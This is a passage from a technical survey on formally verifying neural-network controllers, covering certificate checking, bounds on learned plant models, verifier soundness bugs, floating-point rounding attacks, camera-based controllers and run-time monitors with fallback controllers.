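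To find the relevant regions, the algorithm repeatedly halves the segment between a safe point and an unsafe point until it locates the border. It then follows the border from region to region, like Vincent and Schwager's search but without visiting the interior. This finds the whole border only if the border is connected. In each region, an optimiser looks for a violation. If it finds none and the plant is nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

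The method decided all 24 test cases, proving 17 barrier functions valid and seven invalid. An earlier exact condition requires checking every combination of regions that meet at a border point, up to 2ᵏ − 1 combinations for k regions. Its implementation proved only five of the 24 valid, and those proofs depend on a nonlinear optimiser finding the true optimum.

### What a failed proof means

The fault can lie with the controller, the certificate or the verifier. The undisturbed small loop can show all three:

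- **Controller:** On the box |x| ≤ 6, V = |x| fails at x = 5.5 because the next state is 5.6. The trajectory diverges, so no other V would work there either.
- **Certificate:** Let V = |x| up to |x| = 2 and 4 − |x| from there to 4. At x = 3, V is 1, and at the next state, 2.6, it is 1.4. The trajectory converges, so V is at fault.
- **Verifier:** V = |x| is valid between 1.25 and 2, but plain intervals cannot prove it without splitting.

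If the verifier returns a state where the condition fails, simulating the loop from that state is a good first test. Divergence suggests a problem with the controller, while convergence suggests a problem with the certificate. For a stable loop, converse theorems guarantee under certain conditions that a Lyapunov function exists, but the chosen network may be unable to represent it. Similarly, refuting a candidate barrier function h does not show that the plant can reach an unsafe state.

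Some reported violations are not real. When dReal cannot rule out a solution, it returns "δ-SAT", which means that the formula has a solution if each constraint is allowed to be off by up to δ. Ren and colleagues point out that this leaves the original claim undecided. In the small loop, V = |x| falls by only 0.0002 at x = 4.999, so with δ = 0.001, dReal could report that state as a violation.

Rounding errors cause a similar problem. Before 2026, the verification competition accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. Under the new rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets points, but the organizers no longer use the result to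 mark another tool's proof as wrong. Near an equilibrium, where V changes by tiny amounts, many apparent violations could be this small.

If the verifier runs out of time without finding a violation, any of the three could still be the cause. More splitting may help. Shi and colleagues suggest training further on the bounds, which can make the networks easier to verify even if the condition already holds.

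### How cost grows with the number of states

Branch and bound has to cover the box with smaller boxes, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables n. Wei and colleagues prove worst-case bounds for their algorithm. For a cube of side 1, the number of boxes is at most proportional to

(√n · K/δ)ⁿ with a Lipschitz constant alone

(n · H/δ)ⁿᐟ² with a bound on second derivatives

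With K = H = 1 and δ = 0.001, these expressions give:

| States | Lipschitz constant | Second derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10³ |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Better bounds halve the exponent, but the growth is still exponential. Actual runs can need far fewer boxes because large parts of the state space are easy to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN's final check after CT-BaB visited 14,196 boxes for the pendulum with small torque, 154 million for the planar quadrotor with six states, and 2.7 billion for the one with eight.

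Certifying a larger region also takes more computation. In the small loop, plain interval arithmetic can prove that V decreases on an interval up to 0.167 wide starting at x = 4, but only up to 0.0167 wide starting at x = 4.9. The decrease in V shrinks to zero at the edge of the region of attraction, so the boxes must be smallest near that edge.

The running time of the exact barrier test depends on the number of linear regions along the border, which grows with both neurons and state variables. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, tripling the neurons in a single hidden layer multiplied the running time by 24 with two state variables, by 89 with three and by about 1,000 with four.

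None of these studies goes beyond eight variables. Shi and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and propose splitting on the networks' internal activations as well as on the state. Image verifiers already split on activations to handle thousands of inputs, but these experiments have not yet shown that this works for a Lyapunov condition on a large plant.

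## Learned dynamical models and their error

Every proof so far relies on an update rule for the plant. If that rule is learned from data or simplifies a more complicated formula, the proof covers only the model. The standard way to extend the proof to the plant is to treat the model's error as a disturbance.

### Treating the error as a disturbance

Let p be the plant's true update rule, m the model, π the controller and S a set of states. The argument has two premises, which must hold for every state x in S:

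1. Error bound: |p(x, π(x)) − m(x, π(x))| ≤ ε
2. Robust invariance: m(x, π(x)) + e lies in S for every e with |e| ≤ ε

If the plant starts in S, it stays there. From any x in S, the plant moves to m(x, π(x)) + e, where e is the model's error at x. The error bound gives |e| ≤ ε, so the next state is also in S by robust invariance, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

Only the model's one-step error matters, because each step starts from the plant's actual state. Suppose a model of the small plant has the factor 1.21 instead of 1.2. Without control, its prediction after 50 steps is 51 percent too high. But its one-step error is 0.01|x|, which is at most 0.05 for |x| ≤ 5, and the controlled loop tolerates a total disturbance of 0.75.

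The methods for RPI sets can check robust invariance, with ε added to any outside disturbance. The error bound is harder to establish because it concerns the plant itself. No calculation on the model can prove it, and every way of obtaining it requires some assumption about the plant.

### Starting from a known formula

Sometimes engineers trust a formula for the plant, but their verifier cannot handle it. They can then replace it with a simpler model and calculate the largest difference. Teichrib and Schulze Darup do this for a nonlinear double integrator with the state (a, b):

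a⁺ = a + b + 0.5u + 0.025(a² + b²)

b⁺ = b + u + 0.025(a² + b²)

Both state variables must stay between −6 and 6, and the input between −2 and 2. The permitted states were divided into nine squares with sides of length 4, and each square has its own affine rule, fitted by least squares. The largest error in either variable was 0.1186.

This figure can be checked by hand, since only the squared terms cause an error. If s and t are the distances from the centre of a square in the two directions, the fit leaves an error of 0.025(s² + t² − c), where c depends on the fitted constant. The sum s² + t² ranges from 0 at the centre to 8 at the corners. An error of 0.1186 at the corners means c is about 3.26, whereas c = 4 would keep the error at or below 0.1 everywhere. Least squares minimises the average squared error, but the proof depends on the largest error. Halving the side length of the squares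 would cut the error to a quarter but require four times as many regions.

The controller was a maxout network with five layers of five neurons, trained to imitate MPC. One step of the loop needs 134 binary variables, 9 for the regions and 125 for the network. Teichrib and Schulze Darup found a safe set after 19 iterations of their MILP procedure and a terminal set after another 20. Starting from any state in the safe set, the nonlinear plant therefore satisfies its constraints, enters the terminal set within 20 steps, and stays there.

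The result does not prove convergence to the origin. The model cannot be used to prove it, because with c = 3.26 the rule for the middle square adds about 0.08 to both state variables at the origin, where the real plant would stay at rest.

### Samples and a Lipschitz constant

Without a formula, engineers can measure the error at sampled states and use a Lipschitz constant L of the error to cover the gaps. If the nearest sample x_s is at most r away from x, then

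|e(x)| ≤ |e(x_s)| + L·r

Farsi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Piecewise Learning Framework for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, apply this idea to continuous-time plants. They divide the state space into pieces and fit an affine rule to each piece as data arrive. For each piece, they find the radius of the largest ball that contains no sample. Their error bound is the largest error at any sample, including measurement error, plus that radius times the sum of the plant's and the model's Lipschitz constants. The inputs add a similar term.

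Adding the Lipschitz constants of the plant and the model gives a valid bound on the Lipschitz constant of their error, but the bound can be very loose. If the plant is 1.3x + u and the model is 1.2x + u, their constants in x add up to 2.5, while the error 0.1x has a constant of only 0.1. If samples are 0.1 apart in x, every point between them is within 0.05 of a sample, so the gaps add 0.125 to the error bound with the summed constant and 0.005 with the error's own constant. Engineers can use the smaller constant only if they know in advance how fast the error can change.

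No finite data set can prove a Lipschitz constant. Two samples can show that an assumed value is too small, but the plant's dynamics could always have a narrow spike between sampled points. Farsi and colleagues assume that the constants are known, and suggest starting from a guess and raising it if the data show it is too small.

The number of samples also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If six variables each have a range of width 10, a grid with spacing 0.1 has about 10¹² points. At a thousand measurements per second, collecting them would take 32 years, and some states would still be 0.12 away from the nearest sample. This count covers only the states, and the inputs need to be sampled too.

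The proof of the published bound also has a flaw. It needs a single sample that is close to a given point in both state and input, but Farsi and colleagues measure the largest gap in the states and the largest gap in the inputs separately. Suppose the plant is ẋ = x − u and every sample has u = x. The model ẋ = 0 fits the data exactly, and the computed bound approaches zero as samples accumulate, but the true error at x = 1 and u = 0 is 1. Data recorded under a fixed controller have this weakness because u is then a function of x. Measuring the gap in the combined space of states and inputs would repair the proof but require more samples.

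To certify robust invariance and convergence, Farsi and colleagues extend the learner and verifier of Chen and colleagues so that the verifier also searches for the worst-case model error. On a pendulum, they collected samples only until the error bound was small enough for the proof to succeed. The certified region was clearly larger than the published regions for three other methods, although those methods were given the plant's equations. But the controllers also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

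The pendulum proof applies to a discrete-time approximation with 5-millisecond steps, and the error bound leaves out the approximation's own error. Gravity alone can accelerate this pendulum at 19.6 radians per second squared, which shifts the angle by up to 0.00025 radians per step relative to the approximation. This error is small but belongs in ε. For a more complex system, a skidding vehicle with five state variables, the paper reports simulations and run times but no certified region.

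### All models that fit the data

Set-membership identification assumes a form for the plant's equations and a bound on the measurement noise. It then keeps every model that could have produced the data, and the robustness proof has to hold for all of them.

Suppose we know that the small plant has the form x⁺ = θx + u, and that each measurement of the next state is off by at most 0.1. After subtracting u, we measure 1.25 at x = 1 and 4.75 at x = 4:

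| State | Measured θx | Possible θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.15 to 1.35 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 1.1625 to 1.2125 |

Only factors from 1.1625 to 1.2125 fit both measurements. A model that uses the midpoint of this range has an error of at most 0.025|x| at every state, including states far from the two samples. This bound does not require a dense grid of samples because the form of the equation is assumed.

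If no model of that form fits the data, the form is wrong, but some models may fit even when it is wrong. For example, a plant whose true dynamics are 1.2x + 0.01x³ + u could produce measurements of 1.25 at x = 1 and 5.4 at x = 4. Factors from 1.325 to 1.35 would fit both measurements, but none of them describes the plant near zero, where the factor is 1.2.

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, combine this approach with neural Lyapunov functions. They assume that the plant has the form

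ẋ = A·Z(x, u)

where Z is a known list of functions and A an unknown matrix. For a pendulum, the list contains the angle, its sine, the speed and the torque. Let Z₀ be the matrix of the values of Z at the samples, Z₀† its right inverse, and D the unknown matrix of measurement errors, which satisfies DDᵀ ⪯ ΔΔᵀ for a known Δ. The model's error at any state and input is then D·Z₀†·Z(x, u).

The Lyapunov function V has to decrease for every allowed D. A standard inequality removes D from this condition and leaves

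2∇V·f̂ + α‖Δᵀ∇V‖² + (1/α)‖Z₀†Z‖² < 0

where f̂ is the fitted model of the closed loop. The positive number α balances the two error terms, and training adjusts it together with the controller and V. The solver dReal checks the condition everywhere except in a small ball around the equilibrium, where a separate analysis of the linearised loop takes over.

For the pendulum, Hu and colleagues used 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in each measured derivative, and dReal confirmed the condition. Their other two examples, a chaotic system and a magnetic levitation device, use noise-free data and a list of exactly the right functions. The fit recovers the plant's equations, so these examples do not test how the method handles model error.

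The analysis inside the ball is less rigorous. It needs a bound on the second derivatives of the loop, and Hu and colleagues use the largest value at densely sampled states, which can be lower than the true maximum. They also sample only the small ball, although the argument uses the bound on a larger region around it. A verifier could bound these derivatives over the whole region and fix both problems.

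Combining all measurement errors into one matrix can also make the proof harder as samples are added. Hu and colleagues report this for the pendulum, where the size of Δ grows from 0.1 with 50 samples to 0.45 with 1,000. In the example with θ, each measurement was a separate constraint, so further samples could only narrow the interval.

### Statistical bounds

Conformal prediction bounds a learned model's error without assuming a form for the plant's equations. Engineers measure the model's error on fresh samples and use one of the largest values as the bound. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the samples, it will be no larger than the largest of 999 measured errors with a probability of at least 99.9 percent.

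This guarantee covers one step. Over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps per second, the failure probabilities can add up to 100 percent. Engineers who add them up this way would need about 18 million samples to cover one hour with 99 percent probability.

Designers can record the learned model's largest error in each of 99 complete test runs. The largest of these values bounds the error throughout the next run with 99 percent probability, provided that run has the same length, the same distribution of starting states and the same controller. Retraining the controller changes which states the loop visits, so the old test runs no longer support the bound. Drgoňa and colleagues describe a motion predictor for autonomous driving in which a network predicts another vehicle's steering and acceleration, a physical model turns them into a path, and conformal prediction supplies the margin around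 that path.

A Gaussian process starts from a probability distribution over possible functions and updates it with data. Under suitable assumptions about smoothness and noise, it gives an error band that holds at all states at once with a chosen probability, so the probability applies once to the whole argument instead of to each step. *Safe learning of regions of attraction for uncertain, nonlinear systems with Gaussian processes* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) used this property to certify regions of attraction with high probability. Farsi and colleagues note that the method may not scale well with the number of samples.

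| Source of the bound | Assumption about the plant | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Known formula | the formula is correct | every state in the set |
| Samples and Lipschitz constant | the assumed constant is large enough | every state in the set |
| Set membership | the equation has the assumed form and the noise stays within its limit | every state in the set |
| Gaussian process | the smoothness and noise assumptions hold | every state, with a chosen probability |
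| Conformal prediction | future errors follow the same distribution as the test errors | the next step or run, with a chosen probability |

Only the first three methods can support a certificate in the strict sense, and only if their assumptions are true. For a machine whose equations come from well-tested mechanics, set membership seems the most practical, because a few samples can narrow the possible ranges of the unknown constants. For a plant with no known structure and more than a few state variables, none of the five methods gives an unconditional bound with realistic resources.

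### Constant and proportional errors

The form of the error bound affects what a proof can show. Suppose the factor 1.2 in the small loop may be off by 0.1 in either direction, and no outside disturbance acts. The error is then at most 0.1|x|, and the next state satisfies

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| if |x| ≤ 1.25

|x⁺| ≤ 1.3|x| − 1 if |x| ≥ 1.25

The right-hand side is smaller than |x| for every nonzero |x| below 10/3, so V = |x| proves convergence from all these states. No proof could raise this bound, because a plant with the factor 1.3 that starts at 10/3 stays there.

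On |x| ≤ 5, the error is at most 0.5. Using this constant as the disturbance bound, instead of the bound above, proves only that |x| ≤ 2.5 is invariant and that the state eventually comes within about 0.83 of zero.

The region shrinks because the constant is computed over too large a set. On |x| ≤ m, the model error is at most 0.1m, and the condition for invariance, m ≤ 5(1 − 0.1m), holds up to m = 10/3, so choosing S well recovers the full region. The final error is harder to remove, because any positive constant allows a nonzero model error at x = 0. Repeating the argument inside |x| ≤ 0.83, where the model error is at most 0.083, reduces the final error to 0.14. Each further round divides the final error by six, so it reaches zero only in the limit.

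A proportional bound requires the model and the plant to have the same equilibrium. If the plant also has an unknown offset of up to 0.05, the error bound becomes 0.05 + 0.1|x|, and the state can no longer be guaranteed to reach zero:

| Error bound | Largest certified interval | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | \|x\| ≤ 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.1\|x\| | \|x\| < 3.33 | 0 |
| 0.05 + 0.1\|x\| | \|x\| ≤ 3.17 | 0.1 |

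This difference explains why the methods above reach different conclusions. Hu and colleagues use an error proportional to Z, which is zero at the equilibrium, so they can claim convergence to the equilibrium. Farsi and colleagues use a constant for each piece and prove convergence only to a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. They suggest collecting more samples near the origin to shrink that neighbourhood, or switching to a separate local controller inside it.

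The direction of the error also matters, because underestimating the factor θ can invalidate the proof, while overestimating it only makes the certified region smaller than necessary. If the true θ lies between 1 and 1.8, the small loop converges from every |x| below 1/(θ − 1). This limit is 5 for a factor of 1.2, 4 for 1.25 and 2 for 1.5. At 1.8, the controller only just balances the plant's growth near zero, and nothing converges.

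### Invariant sets for network models

When the model is a neural network, a verifier can analyze it directly. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, take a ReLU network as the update rule and look for a control-invariant set, in which every state has at least one permitted input that keeps the next state in the set. The result is not tied to one controller, so an MPC controller can choose any permitted input that keeps the state inside.

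The method divides the safe states into boxes and shrinks the set in rounds:

1. For each box, a mixed-integer program looks for a single input that moves the whole box into the current set.
2. If it finds none, the method splits the box and tries again, down to a minimum size.
3. It removes the smallest boxes that still fail, and starts the next round with the remaining set.
4. It stops when a round removes nothing.

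The method takes at most one more round than there are smallest boxes, so it always terminates, though it may return an empty set. The size of each mixed-integer program grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With six variables, each spanning a range of width 10, boxes with sides of 0.1 would again number 10¹².

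MPC then needs only one extra constraint, that the next state lies in the set. With this constraint, the optimisation problem has a solution at every step if the controller starts in the set. This property, called recursive feasibility, prevents the controller from reaching a state where no permitted plan exists.

The theorems assume that the network predicts the next state exactly, so they establish robust invariance only for ε = 0. The same limitation applies to the quadrotor model in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark. An invariant set for an exact model can have no margin for error. For example, with x⁺ = 1.2x + u and |u| ≤ 1, the largest control-invariant set is |x| ≤ 5. At x = 5, only u = −1 keeps the state in the set, and it holds the state at exactly 5. If the plant adds 0.01 at each step, the state moves to 5.01, 5.022 and 5.036 even with u = −1, and no permitted input can bring it back.

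The method could account for the error by enlarging each box's predicted image by ε before checking that it fits in the set. In the small example, ε = 0.1 would shrink the result to |x| ≤ 4.5. The engineers would still have to establish ε by one of the methods above.

### Models that are stable by construction

Some learned models cannot diverge, whatever the training data. In a deep Koopman model, one network converts the measurements into new coordinates, a matrix K advances them by one step, and a second network converts them back. The predictions settle if all eigenvalues of K have magnitude below 1. Drgoňa and colleagues describe how to ensure this by writing

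K = UΣV

where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and Σ is diagonal. A sigmoid function keeps the entries of Σ between two chosen limits. If the upper limit is below 1, each step shortens the vector of new coordinates, so it converges to zero.

The guarantee depends on how training enforces orthogonality. Building U and V from reflections makes them exactly orthogonal, but using a penalty in the training loss makes them only approximately orthogonal, so K then needs a separate check after training. The construction also excludes stable matrices that lengthen some vectors before shrinking them.

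Port-Hamiltonian networks build in an energy balance instead. With H(x) as the stored energy, the model has the form

ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Gu, y = Gᵀ∇H

Separate networks represent H, J, R and G. Writing J = S − Sᵀ and R = LLᵀ guarantees that J neither creates nor destroys energy and that R can only dissipate it. The energy then changes at the rate

dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + yᵀu ≤ yᵀu

so the model never stores more energy than it receives through its input. This property is called passivity.

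A passive model can still come to rest at the wrong point. With one state variable, J = 0, R = 1 and H = ½(x − 1)², the model without input settles at 1, even if the plant's equilibrium is at 0. Drgoňa and colleagues mention two remedies. The training loss can penalise a nonzero gradient of H at known equilibria, or an input-convex network can represent H and give it a minimum at the right place. Convexity can be too restrictive, for example when the plant has several separate equilibria.

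A model's stability implies nothing about the plant's stability unless an error bound connects the two. Suppose we fit a model to the uncontrolled small plant, x⁺ = 1.2x, and ensure that the model is stable by keeping its factor at or below 0.99. The best fit is x⁺ = 0.99x. Its predictions converge to zero while the plant diverges, and the constraint causes a one-step error of 0.21|x|.

For a model x⁺ = ax with a between 0 and 1 and an error of at most η|x|, the plant is guaranteed to converge if a + η < 1. With a = 0.99, this guarantee requires η < 0.01, but the actual error is 0.21|x|.

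A model that fits its data well can be misleading outside the region the data covers. Let the plant be x⁺ = 0.95x + 0.01x³ and the model x⁺ = 0.95x. On |x| ≤ 1 the error is at most 0.01, and the model converges to zero from every starting state. The plant converges to zero only from |x| < √5 ≈ 2.24. From x = 3 it moves to 3.12, then 3.27, and keeps growing.

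## From the verified model to the deployed system

A certificate can fail once the controller runs on a real machine, even if the bound on the model's error is valid. The verifier may contain a bug, and the onboard computer rounds its numbers. A camera provides an image instead of the state, and conditions may fall outside the set the proof assumed.

### Bugs in the verifier

A programming error can make a verifier return "holds" for a false claim, even if its method is sound on paper. Such errors are hard to notice because when one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be valid or may result from a bug. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the competition's transformer benchmark, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

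Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built tests with known answers by planting counterexamples in small classifiers:

1. For each chosen input, pick a random point near the edge of the box of allowed inputs, and a wrong label for it.
2. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin.
3. At the same time, run an attack that searches for other errors, and train the network to correct them. Each round reuses the attack's results from up to 300 earlier rounds, since fixing one error can bring back another.
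4. Discard every planted counterexample that a much stronger attack can find.

This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues measured, they were on average less than 0.001 away from a correctly classified input, while the boxes extended 0.2 or 0.5 in each direction. A "holds" on any of these instances reveals a bug:

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs |
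|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 10 when splitting on neurons, 7 when splitting on inputs |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 10 when splitting on neurons, 4 when splitting on inputs |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh and transformers | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none (transformers not supported) | 0 |
| PyRAT | none (transformers not supported) | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both used the software library auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and averages the values inside. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and computed wrong bounds without warning when it did not. Its developers have fixed the bug, but the episode shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

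The 2026 competition included a newer version of this benchmark with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT eight, while Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA received none. α,β-CROWN found 45 correct counterexamples, against 39 for Vibecheck and 7 for PyRAT, but its team also designed the benchmark, so its result was not fully blind.

Over the whole regular track, Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for the tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The count includes "violated" answers without a valid counterexample, so not every incorrect result is a false proof. Agate's developer, for instance, reports a late bug that corrupted the tool's counterexamples.

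A tool can also avoid penalties without being sound. SobolBox evaluates the network at sampled inputs, searches for the extremes of the network's output, and reports "holds" if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound, but the competition credited 204 of them because a "holds" counts as correct unless some tool produces a counterexample.

A stronger safeguard is a verifier that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. For the small network on the interval from 0 to 2, the proof of u ≥ −1 needs only the slope α = 1 for the second neuron. The checker inserts that slope into the linear bound without repeating the search for it, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the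 competition is to require proofs for "holds" answers.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and evaluates the small network at x = 11.6. Then z₂ = 8.28 is exact, but z₁ = 10.28 becomes 10.3, and the output is

u = 1 − 10.3 + 8.28 = −1.02

This violates the bound |u| ≤ 1, which holds for every real x. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so the same effect is roughly ten thousand times smaller.

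The order of addition also affects the result. If we round to three significant digits after each step, (1 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1, because each small term is lost when added to 1, but 1 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. Different processors and software libraries add terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit these differences. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on the exact MILP encoding, and robustly trained image classifiers. Their attack has three steps:

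1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the network is robust around it.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed image where the correct label has the smallest lead.
3. Make tiny random changes to that image, staying within the allowed range, until rounding errors flip the label.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five ways of computing the network's convolution layers. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 32:

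| Computation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Central processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Central processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attacks, 82 broke a claim the verifier had proved. The Winograd algorithm is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors.

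The incomplete verifier CROWN was less vulnerable to this method. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds need a larger margin. Jia and Rinard then designed a network to defeat it. In exact arithmetic, one neuron stays just below its switching point for every allowed input, but rounding errors can activate it, and a later layer can multiply the tiny result by ten million. A certification authority that accepts finished networks from a vendor would have to consider this kind of attack.

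*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should target the deployed network instead of the theoretical one. Because the order of additions depends on the hardware and software, an attacker can design a network that misbehaves only in some environments. Verifying in higher precision does not solve this problem unless the deployed network also runs in that precision.

Rounding is easier to handle for most controllers than for classifiers. A rounding error in u acts on the plant like a small disturbance, so engineers can add a proven bound on it to d. An error of 0.00001 would lower the small loop's tolerance from 0.75 to 0.74999. A controller that picks from a list of actions can change its choice when two scores are almost equal, but a closed-loop proof can cover both choices. In both cases, the engineers need a proven bound on the rounding error for the actual implementation.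 Some closed-loop proofs, such as Teichrib and Schulze Darup's stability condition, tolerate very little rounding error.

Jia and Rinard discuss three remedies:

- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier computes with fractions. The result then holds only for an exact implementation of the network, which common software does not provide.
- **Directed rounding.** The verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and adds the errors that the deployed network can make. The proof is valid only for the stated implementation.
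- **Quantisation.** All weights and neuron outputs are multiples of fixed step sizes, so every exact sum is a multiple of some number q. If the computer's error is below q/2, rounding to the nearest multiple of q removes it completely.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for calculations on the CPU. They ran it on a machine with a GPU in the 2026 competition, so the claim may not cover all of PyRAT's competition results.

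The small network shows why the 2026 competition stopped accepting counterexamples slightly outside the input limits. The claim that u ≥ −0.8 for x between 0 and 1 is true, but the output at x = 1.00005 is −0.80004, so this point could have counted as a counterexample under the old tolerance. The organizers compute the output with one fixed version of the reference software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this computation also rounds, so results in extremely close cases still depend on numerical details.

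### Cameras and image models

A bounded-error sensor model assumes that the controller receives the state plus a small error. A controller with a camera instead receives thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down exactly which images are possible at a given state. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* addresses this by training a second network to produce the camera image for a given state.

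The application is a taxiing aircraft, as in Vincent and Schwager's largest example, with its sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ as the state. Ladner and colleagues describe the combined network, which has two further inputs, z₁ and z₂, that represent changes in the environment and range from −0.8 to 0.8. With G as the image model and π as the controller, the verifier analyses

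u = π(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

This function has four inputs instead of thousands, so splitting the input box is practical. A proof about the function covers every state in the chosen set and every image that G can produce for those states. The proof covers the real aircraft only if G can produce every image the camera might deliver, and the verifier cannot check that.

Suppose a camera measures x in the small loop, and the controller misreads x by at most 0.5 on any image the camera's image model can produce. A proof would then show that |x| ≤ 4.5 is invariant without outside disturbance. Now suppose glare, which the model never learned, makes the controller read every state as 4 too low. From x = 4, the controller applies u = 0 and the state moves to 4.8, then to 5.12. After that, no permitted input can bring the state back to |x| ≤ 4.5.

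Another benchmark in the competition tests whether an image model is consistent. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Each of the 21 claims is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of them and found counterexamples to 12. A proof shows only that the two networks agree. Because they were trained together, they could share the same errors about real images.

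A real image will also almost never match a generated one pixel for pixel. To apply to real images, the proof would have to cover a margin around each generated image, which brings back thousands of uncertain inputs.

The MetaRoom benchmark produces images by projecting a dense three-dimensional scan of a room onto the camera, rather than using a learned image model. Its instances concern an image classifier whose input pixels are each bounded by the values they can take as the camera moves slightly. The best tools decided 99 of 100 instances, but the example movements in the benchmark's description are only a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Projecting a scan gives a more trustworthy set of images than a trained generator does, but a moving vehicle would need proofs for far larger changes of position.

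### Replacing the controller by linear pieces

Even with four inputs, the taxiing controller is a large network to analyse at every time step. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) approximates a controller by linear pieces with an error band. On each region of states, the claim has the form

Ax + b + ℓ ≤ u ≤ Ax + b + h

where ℓ and h are the lower and upper limits of the band. If the claim holds for all z₁ and z₂, the closed-loop analysis can replace both networks by the linear formula and treat the band as a disturbance.

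For the small network on the interval from 0 to 2, one such piece is −0.5x − 0.375 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x. The undisturbed loop then becomes

x⁺ = 0.7x − 0.1875 + e, with |e| ≤ 0.1875

The formula no longer contains neurons, so any method for linear systems with disturbance applies. However, it allows a wider set of next states than the real loop does. At x = 0, for example, it allows a next state of −0.375, although the real loop stays at 0.

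The LinearizeNN benchmark contains 60 claims of this kind for the taxiing controller. Nine tools decided all of them in 2026, finding that 59 hold and one is false. SuperSimple, which does not split the input set, proved only 14. The false claim shows why the bands need a proof, since engineers who estimated that band from samples could have used it in a closed-loop analysis without noticing the error. The 59 true claims still depend on the image model.

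### Monitors and fallback controllers

A certificate no longer applies if the disturbance exceeds d. A run-time monitor, a program that checks the proof's assumptions while the system operates, can detect this. In the small loop, it can compute the last disturbance as w = x⁺ − 1.2x − u.

Whether the alarm comes in time depends on the state. Suppose the proof assumes d = 0.3, and the disturbance then rises to a constant 0.5. If the loop has settled within |x| ≤ 0.5, the first step under the larger disturbance moves the state to at most 0.7, well inside the maximal RPI set for d = 0.5, which is |x| ≤ 2.5. At x = 3.5, still in the certified set for d = 0.3, the same disturbance moves the state to 3.7 and then 3.94. The controller is already using its full input of −1, so an alarm would help only if there were a stronger actuator or another way to end the manoeuvre safely.

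A monitor can also supervise a network that nobody has verified. This requires a simple fallback controller with a known RPI set S. At each step:

1. The unverified network proposes an input u.
2. The monitor checks whether the next state would lie in S for every allowed disturbance.
3. If so, the system applies u. Otherwise, it applies the fallback controller's input.

Every next state lies in S, whatever the size of the unverified network, because either the monitor checked it or S is invariant under the fallback controller. In the small loop with d = 0.1, the two-neuron controller can serve as the fallback, with S as the interval |x| ≤ 4.5. The monitor then accepts any permitted input up to −0.4 at x = 4, but only −1 at x = 4.5.

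This arrangement guarantees that the state stays in S, but not that it converges, since the unverified network could keep it moving around inside S. Like any other proof, the guarantee also relies on the plant model and sensors. If the true state is 4 but the sensor reads 3, the monitor accepts inputs up to 0.8, and an input of 0.8 would move the state to 5.6. To prevent this, the monitor has to check every state consistent with the reading, and the fallback controller needs a set that is invariant under the same reading errors.

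A monitor cannot correct a wrong specification either, because it enforces the constraints that the engineers wrote down.

### Evidence for aviation authorities

In aviation, the manufacturer has to convince a certification authority that a learned component is safe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this in 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Collins also contributed a benchmark to the verification competition. According to the benchmark's description, tests of correctness and robustness are crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions.

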